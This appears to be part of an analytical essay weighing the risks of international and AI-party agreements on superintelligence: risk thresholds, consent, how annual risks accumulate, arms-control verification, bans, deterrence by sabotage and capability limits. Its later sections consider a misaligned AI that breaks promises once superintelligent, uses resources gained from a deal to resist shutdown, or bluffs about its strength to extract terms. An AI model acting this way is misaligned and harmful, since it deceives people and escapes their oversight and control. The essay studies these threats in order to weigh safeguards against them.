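| Russell's threshold | Refuse, because 1% is at least a million times too high |

Most of these rules weigh against the 1% agreement, and the others might favor it only if the benefits are very large or we take a narrow view of who counts. This is a good reason for caution, but it isn't conclusive, because three of the rules that reject the agreement depend on the assumption that refusing it is fairly safe.

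### When the stakes have no limit

Allowing no chance of extinction would rule out every option, including refusing an AI agreement, since people would still face asteroids, wars and AI systems that others built without one. Some people would say that no chance is acceptable because extinction is infinitely bad, but that gives no way to choose between options. Any chance of an infinite loss has an infinite expected loss, so a 1% risk would count as no worse than a one-in-a-trillion risk.

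Infinite gains cause the opposite problem. In some of Growiec and Prettner's cases, people never tire of extra consumption and care a lot about the distant future, so a successful AI is worth infinitely much. The model's planner then accepts any chance of extinction short of certainty, even 99.9999%, which is a reason to reject the assumption of infinite gains. In other cases the future is infinitely valuable with or without AI, so the model gives no way to compare the options.

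One repair is to choose whichever option has the lowest probability of extinction and consider everything else only to break ties. This rule does rank the options, but it would require the world to spend all its spare income on slightly lowering a one-in-a-trillion risk, even if millions of people went hungry as a result.

Another approach is to ignore any risk below some tiny probability. This works only if the limit applies to the total risk, because otherwise people can divide a large risk into small ones. A thousand projects, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity, together carry a one-in-a-million chance, even if each is below the limit.

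Treating extinction as an enormous but finite loss is more sensible. Kent did this even when he counted 10¹⁷ future lives. On this view, tiny risks can be worth taking for a good enough reason, and a lower risk is always better than a higher one.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone

A patient who agrees to dangerous surgery risks his own life, but with superintelligence a few people would choose for everyone, and nobody could decline. Russell raised this objection when he asked Whitworth who has the right to make humanity go extinct "without asking us."

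Even purely selfish people would give different answers. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to every life. By Bostrom's formula, a person with ten years left should accept up to a 67% chance of immediate death, while a child with 75 years left should accept no more than 21%. Both would face the same risk, and 40% would be acceptable to the first person but far too high for the child.

The people most likely to make the decision may be especially willing to gamble. Growiec and Prettner suspect that political leaders and the heads of AI companies are unusually tolerant of existential risk. They may also stand to gain much more power or wealth than others if the gamble succeeds, while each has only one life to lose. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors should be willing to take even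 larger risks.

Fortune (2026) reports that Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop but fear that competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. An agreement could free them from a risk they feel forced to take.

Consent also requires people to know the odds. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered in September 2026 that leading researchers routinely discuss chances of catastrophe of 10%, 20% or more. People who had never heard those numbers can't have agreed to the risk.

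Unanimous consent is impossible among eight billion people. If anyone could veto a risk, someone would also veto the risks of refusing it. Governments usually solve this by having elected bodies decide, but an agreement between the United States and China would be made by governments whose citizens are about a fifth of humanity, and the other four fifths would face the same risk without a vote.

Kent recommended agreeing on acceptable risk limits in advance, involving experts who have no stake in the experiment, and basing the limits on majority opinion. NDTV reported that Russell similarly urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. Setting a limit early helps because a government already considering a tempting deal may choose a limit that the deal meets.

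People not yet born can't consent, but others can decide how much to protect them. The British waste guidelines that Kent used call for protecting people at any time in the future at least as well as people alive now, but economic models that discount the future give less weight to people who live later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, welfare 196 years from now counts only about 0.3% as much as welfare today. In one of Growiec and Prettner's examples, with 30% growth and risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after AI took over.

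Kent admitted that it is hard to say who is harmed if future generations never exist. This difficulty doesn't arise if humans permanently lose control but survive, because their descendants would exist and would live with the result of a decision somebody else made.

### How small annual risks add up

A risk that looks small for one year can become very large over the life of an agreement. If the chance of disaster is p each year, and each year is independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is:

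**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Tegmark and his students use the same reasoning to define a "control half-life," the time after which humans have a 50% chance of still being in control.

| Annual risk | Total over 50 years | Total over 1,000 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | over 99.9% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% | 693 years |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% | about 6,900 years |
| One in 100 million | 0.00005% | 0.001% | about 69 million years |

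Even physicists have overlooked how a small risk accumulates over time. The collider report that gave the bound of 2 in 100 million per decade also stated that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. If the risk were at that bound, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in those 50 million decades would be about 63%.

Any constant annual risk of disaster, however small, makes disaster nearly certain over a long enough period. The total risk stays limited only if the annual risk keeps falling fast enough. If the annual risk is 1% for the first decade and halves at the start of each new decade, the total risk is about 10% after ten years and 17% after forty, and it never exceeds about 18%.

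Most of that risk comes at the beginning, so early improvements matter most. But the improvement also has to continue, because if the annual risk halves each decade until it reaches about 0.1% and then stays there, the total risk over 1,000 years is about 68%.

The risk of a fatal violation might easily rise over the life of an AI agreement, because cheaper training makes violations easier to hide and AIs may become better at concealment. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every decade, the total over 50 years is about 27%, compared with 5% if it stayed constant.

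These totals are too high if the annual risk is uncertain. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be completely trustworthy or to pose a 2% risk every year. The average risk in the first year is 1%, but the total over 50 years is about 32%, compared with about 39% for a constant 1% annual risk. The total can never exceed 50%, because a trustworthy AI adds no risk however long it stays in use.

An agreement with no end date should therefore have a limit on its total risk as well as on its annual risk. If the parties would accept a total of 1%, a 50-year agreement could carry a constant risk of about one in 5,000 per year, and a 1,000-year agreement about one in 100,000. In a permanent agreement, any constant annual risk would eventually exceed the 1% total, so the parties would have to keep reducing it. They could start at about one in 2,000 per year if they halved the risk every decade.

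No government can promise that. It could instead agree to a fixed term and renew only if the monitors can show that the annual risk has fallen. At 0.1% a year, the total risk over a 30-year agreement would be about 3%. At the end of the term, the parties would have to judge the risk of letting the agreement expire, and by then a superintelligence might be strong enough to influence their decision.

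## When is an imperfectly verified agreement better than refusing it?

A limit on acceptable risk can rule out an agreement even when refusing it would be more dangerous. The political scientist Stephen Meyer objected to a similar rule in arms control, that a treaty could serve the national interest only if it was 100% verifiable. In *Verification and risk in arms control* (Meyer, 1984), he proposed comparing the threat from undetected cheating with the threat from unconstrained military activity. If a rival could hide 50 missiles under a treaty but would openly build 500 without one, the treaty may be worth signing even if monitors never find the 50. The comparison must include what the country itself gives up, since without the treaty it could build more missiles too.

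Meyer concluded that a treaty's verifiability is not fixed, because governments change their criteria as the political environment changes. Insisting on certainty would exclude some of the most valuable agreements. The SIPRI study pointed out in 1985 that negotiators who accepted only unambiguous verification could not ban chemical weapons or all nuclear tests.

J. C. Garnett considered the extreme case, in which monitoring can't help at all, in *The Risks Associated with Unverifiable Arms Control Treaties* (1986). Meyer's comparison then depends entirely on how much the other side wants to cheat and how much harm its cheating could do.

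### Two treaties that critics called unverifiable

President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention bans countries from keeping such weapons but provides no way to check compliance. The Soviet Union joined but kept a large secret program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the United States could not make it explain further.

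In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Spring (1999), an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, counts the Biological Weapons Convention among the worst failures of arms control. Spring writes that the lack of verification let the Soviets violate it "at will," and that Iraq built a biological arsenal despite it. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) are also wary of arms control, but they think the convention may be valuable because it sets an international norm, even if some countries inevitably violate it.

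The convention was probably worth signing by Meyer's test. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it lost little, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviets would presumably have had a biological program even without the convention, and more countries might have started one. But nobody can count the programs the norm prevented. The argument also depends on the nuclear deterrent, and a country that had suffered a decisive violation would have nothing similar to fall back on.

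The US Senate made the opposite choice about the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on October 13, 1999, when it voted 51 to 48 against ratification, which required a two-thirds majority. Spring had published his case against the treaty six days earlier, arguing that monitors could not reliably detect small underground tests. He cited press reports that American intelligence could not tell whether Russia had carried one out that September. He also thought that the American arsenal would deteriorate without testing, and that Russia or China could veto any penalty in the UN Security Council.

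The Clinton administration promised to leave the treaty if officials could no longer certify an essential weapon. Spring doubted that any president would leave, because the United States had stayed in the treaty limiting missile defenses long after he thought it had become dangerous. But the United States left the missile defense treaty in 2002, which weakens his point.

The United States remained free to test after rejecting the test ban, but it did not test in the next two decades. The vote also blocked on-site inspections, which could have improved the monitoring that some senators doubted. The treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and it can't enter into force without American ratification. American agencies could still listen for explosions, but they had no right to demand a visit to a site like the one that had puzzled them in September. Inspectors might still have missed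 the smallest tests, though, and better detection would not have addressed the worry about the American arsenal.

### The break-even detection probability

Meyer's comparison becomes a calculation if the two threats are chances of the same catastrophe. The agreement is better when its residual risk is lower than the baseline risk of refusing it, b:

**v × (1 − d × r) × h < b**

Solving for d gives the detection probability that the monitors must exceed:

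**d > (1 − b / (v × h)) / r**

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the other party attempts a violation (v = 0.2), any unstopped violation is decisive (h = 1), and governments stop 90% of the violations they detect in time (r = 0.9). With a baseline risk of 5%, the agreement is better if the detection probability (d) exceeds about 83%. With a baseline risk of 1%, no detection probability is enough, because even with perfect monitoring, governments would fail to stop one violation in ten, leaving a 2% risk.

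| Baseline risk | Break-even d if r = 90% | Break-even d if r = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No d is enough | No d is enough |
| 2% | 100% | No d is enough |
| 5% | 83% | No d is enough |
| 10% | 56% | 100% |
| 15% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% or more | Any d will do | Any d will do |

*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) reports that in 1979 American intelligence agencies called their confidence in detecting a violation "high" if the chance of detection was at least 90%, and "low" if it was between 10% and 50%. With a 5% baseline and r at 90%, the agreement above would need monitoring just short of high confidence, but with a 15% baseline, low confidence could be enough.

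Two governments that agree completely about the monitoring could still disagree about whether to accept the agreement, because one thinks refusal carries a 1% risk and the other thinks 15%. More inspections would not settle that dispute. The chance of an attempted violation, v, matters nearly as much as the risk of refusal. With the baseline at 5% and r at 90%, the break-even d falls from 83% to 56% if v is 10%, and rises to 97% if v is 40%.

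An agreement can pass this test and still be very dangerous. A residual risk of 4% is better than a baseline of 5%, but it is millions of times higher than the limits Russell proposed for extinction risk. The test only compares two options, so it can't show that either is acceptable.

### How an agreement can add risk

The formula assumes that the agreement's only danger is a violation. If the agreement also adds a risk of its own, a, the condition becomes:

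**d > (1 − (b − a) / (v × h)) / r**

In the example with a 5% baseline, an added risk of one percentage point raises the break-even d from 83% to 89%, and an added risk of three points raises it to 100%. If the added risk is any larger, the agreement is worse than refusal even with perfect monitoring.

An imperfectly verified agreement can add risk by creating false confidence. Spring thought the test ban was worse than the Biological Weapons Convention in this respect. Everyone could see that nobody was checking for biological weapons, but the test ban's elaborate monitoring system would encourage people to treat finding no evidence of a test as proof that there had been none.

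A formula in O'Neill's paper shows how this could happen even to careful officials. They start with an estimate of the chance that the other side is cheating and update it according to the strength of the new evidence. Suppose they think the chance is 5%, and they receive evidence that is ten times as likely if the other side is cheating as if it is complying. They should then raise their estimate to about 34%.

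Suppose the officials then install better monitors, whose evidence is twice as strong. They expect these monitors to deter the other side, so they lower their prior belief in cheating from 5% to 1%. When the monitors raise an alarm, the officials put the chance of cheating at only 17%. O'Neill considers this doubt healthy because it comes from confidence that the monitors deter violations. But if the other side has found a gap and was never deterred, the officials should have kept their prior at 5% and put the chance of cheating at 51% after the alarm. They might therefore dismiss an alarm they should have acted on.

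An agreement can also shift competition toward whatever it leaves out. The 1922 naval treaty limited battleships, so other countries built cruisers, destroyers and submarines instead. By Spring's account, the United States had lost its parity with Britain and its lead over Japan by 1930, and few Americans seemed concerned. A treaty that limits only the training of AI models could encourage developers to get more out of the models they already have.

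With an AI, the more serious danger is that the computing power, money or contact with officials it gains from a deal could help it resist shutdown. If monitors detect 90% of violations and people stop 90% of those detected, the residual risk in the example is 3.8%, below the 5% baseline. If the AI's new resources reduce the chance of stopping a detected violation to 60%, the risk rises to 9.2%, even though the monitors still detect 90% of violations.

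### Refusing to build it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to ban superintelligence everywhere. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they argue that few governments would want to break the ban once they understood that a superintelligence would kill their own leaders along with everyone else. If they are right, v in the formula would be very low.

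They accept that some government might take the gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the evidence points to near-certain death. This would deter leaders only if they believed it, and many AI researchers consider the risk serious but much lower. The ban therefore has to work even against a government that thinks it has a 95% chance of success.

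Yudkowsky and Soares plan for this by including monitoring and, as a last resort, military force. Their precedents are the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 and the eighty years since 1945 without a large nuclear war. The nuclear record is less reassuring for a ban on superintelligence. They mention North Korea because it has never used its bombs, but it built them in defiance of international law. If building a superintelligence kills everyone, one violation like North Korea's would be fatal. Attacking data centers in a major nuclear power would also be far more dangerous than attacking Iran was.

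Still, a ban only has to be better than the alternative. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials in a race might tolerate a 10% or higher risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. If three governments each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 27%. In the example above, a ban would be safer than that even without monitoring, because the chance of an attempted violation is only 20%. People who expect a race to be much safer will require better monitoring before they accept a ban.

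A ban may also be easier to monitor now than later. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, points out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that the Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of a large AI data center in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images. He also warns that falling resource needs could make monitoring harder within a few years. That is a good reason to sign early, but a ban that passed the break-even test at first could fail it later.

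### Threatening sabotage instead

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a promise to stop would work. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and that each side would continue in secret because it feared the other was doing the same. They are criticizing a voluntary pause without verification or the threat of force, so their argument is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who want both, or Miotti, who wants monitoring backed by sanctions and export controls.

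Hendrycks and colleagues would rely instead on what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start with espionage and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks, and then bomb data centers. A state could try to protect its project by building underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Knowing this, governments would not try for dominance.

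Deterrence by threat of sabotage has the great advantage of not requiring trust or a signed treaty. Like an early ban, it aims to stop the project before anyone has a finished superintelligence. But a government can't sabotage a project it hasn't found, so deterrence depends on detection as much as a treaty does. Spies would also have to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial project, and a mistake could start a war.

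Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They recommend that states tell each other how they would escalate, accept inspections and agree not to harden their data centers. These are all forms of agreement, so deterrence and a treaty overlap. Suppose spies alone would find a dangerous project half the time, and sabotage would stop 90% of the projects they found. A project would then escape 55% of the time, or 28% if inspections raised the chance of finding it to 80%.

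The threat also has to be believable. In one of four arms-control violations that Koch and colleagues examined, the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that the treaty limiting missile defenses forbade. It expected the Americans to see the radar but assumed their response would be mild. The United States insisted for more than six years that the Soviets dismantle it, and eventually they gave in. If a violator had already built a superintelligence, other countries might not have six years to persuade it to back down.

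In the other three cases, the violator usually cared more about breaking the rules than the enforcers cared about stopping it. Superintelligence could be different because the enforcers might believe their own survival was at stake. That belief is probably the best reason to expect a strong response, but it also makes a false alarm more dangerous.

Koch and colleagues quote the strategist Colin Gray's argument that states can achieve arms control only when they don't need it. The break-even formula shows why this is a serious problem. An agreement could do the most good when rivals are hostile, because the baseline risk is high. But hostility also makes violations more likely, which raises the detection probability the agreement needs.

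### Delay and capability limits

Governments could also wait until monitoring improved. Suppose an agreement would have a residual risk of 9.2% if the parties signed it today, but only 3.8% if they waited three years for better monitors. If the risk of catastrophe while they waited was 1% a year, the total risk of waiting would be about 6.7%, so waiting would be better. If the risk was 3% a year, the total would be about 12.2%, so signing now would be better. The two choices are equally risky at about 1.9% a year.

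Waiting is safe only if other developers wait too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that in 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for an international body that could slow the most advanced development if necessary. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the companies would agree on these limits and need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

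The proposal would let people keep the benefits of AI in medicine, science and cyber defense while they learned from each step. If the steps were small enough, early mistakes might be survivable, so h would start low. Governments also wouldn't have to agree now on whether superintelligence can ever be safe.

The limits would work only if people could measure what they limited. Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to cooperate but replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If the limits were based on perplexity, monitors could measure it accurately for every model and still miss a company that had exceeded the intended limit.

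Someone would also have to judge when the safeguards were adequate. If the judges had a 99% chance of being right at each of ten steps, and any mistake was decisive, the total risk of a decisive mistake would be about 9.6%. The risk would probably be concentrated in the later steps, where the models would be strongest and earlier experience least useful. An agreement among a few companies would leave other developers free to continue. OpenAI's post describes countries as having a growing stake in the most capable systems, and that stake gives governments a reason to resist the limits.

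### Accepting an AI's promise

Advocates of deals, such as Salib and Goldstein, think some agreement with a misaligned AI is better than conflict, but their proposals mostly concern AIs that could not easily win.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a more ambitious deal in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*. People let a young AI grow into a superintelligence, and in return it promises to spend part of the universe's resources on a future they would like. To make the offer as tempting as possible, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that a reckless developer is two months from building another superintelligence, which would kill everyone and destroy the first AI. Both sides therefore seem to have strong reasons to agree.

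The break-even method makes the deal look easy to justify. If the reckless developer had a 90% chance of causing the catastrophe, people would be better off accepting the deal as long as the first AI had more than a 10% chance of keeping its word.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the chance is far lower. They argue that people keep promises partly because evolution gave them an instinctive dislike of cheating, and that AI training would be unlikely to produce the same instinct. Once the AI was superintelligent, nobody could punish it, so it would have no practical reason to keep its promise either. Even if the young AI was sincere, it might not be able to bind its later self, just as adults don't feel bound by what they promised at age four.

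The decision has been compared to buying a used car. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, an $8,000 car is a good buy only if it has more than an 80% chance of working. But a dealer who sees that a customer can't tell a working car from a broken one will sell them the broken one. Similarly, an AI that knows people will accept a 10% chance of honesty has no reason to offer them anything better. A desperate buyer is in the worst position, because needing a car doesn't make the dealer more honest.

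Binding promises are possible in principle. Researchers at MIRI wrote a program called FairBot that reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They proved that two versions of FairBot always cooperate, even if their code is quite different. Two superintelligences might be able to make deals this way, but people can't yet read an AI well enough to know what it will do after it becomes far more capable.

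This objection is strong against letting an AI become a superintelligence in return for a promise, but weaker against smaller deals. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that weaker AIs may keep their word, especially if their training taught them to talk like honorable people. The objection would also be weaker if interpretability researchers learned to predict how a model would behave as it became more capable. The two-month emergency seems to force a deal only because it leaves out the option of governments stopping the reckless developer.

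Historical cases give another reason for caution. Koch and colleagues found that governments are more likely to violate agreements they were forced to accept. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles after losing the First World War, but its military never accepted the treaty's limits and evaded them. By 1927 Britain and France were tired of enforcing them. An AI that agrees because its developer could otherwise delete it would be in a similar position, and its monitors could also tire of enforcing the agreement.

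### When refusing is no longer possible

The last case is an agreement offered by an AI that people can no longer stop. The baseline risk of refusing may be close to 100%, so almost any terms would pass the break-even test. Passing is therefore very weak evidence that the terms are good. A robbery victim who hands over a wallet also picks the better option, but nobody would call the exchange a fair agreement.

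The word "agreement" is also misleading here. If the AI can't be stopped, people have already lost control of their future, whether or not they sign. That loss is an existential catastrophe unless the AI chooses to give control back. An agreement could still affect whether people survive and how well they live, which matters enormously. But people can't use it to accept or refuse the original risk, because that choice ended when someone built the system.

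Such an AI's reason for wanting an agreement would matter. If it needed people for something, such as running power stations, a refusal would set it back, and people would have some bargaining power. If it cared whether people consented, it might respect a refusal. If neither was true, it would have little reason to keep its side, and the offer might be a way to keep people quiet while it prepared.

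The AI might also be bluffing. An AI that people could still shut down would have good reason to claim that they couldn't. Suppose people value keeping control at 100, living under the AI's terms at 40, and destruction at 0. If they refuse, they keep control if the AI is bluffing and are destroyed if it isn't. Accepting is then better only if they are more than 60% sure that the AI is as strong as it claims. If they think there is a 50% chance that the AI would destroy them instead of honoring its terms, accepting is better only if they are more than 80% sure of its strength.

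These values are arbitrary, but with any values the decision would depend on how strong officials believe the AI is, and the AI has good reason to influence that belief. Officials would need evidence of its strength that it hadn't supplied or tampered with, such as a test of whether engineers could still cut its power. Running that test might provoke the conflict they were trying to avoid, so they should run it before the AI is strong enough to resist.
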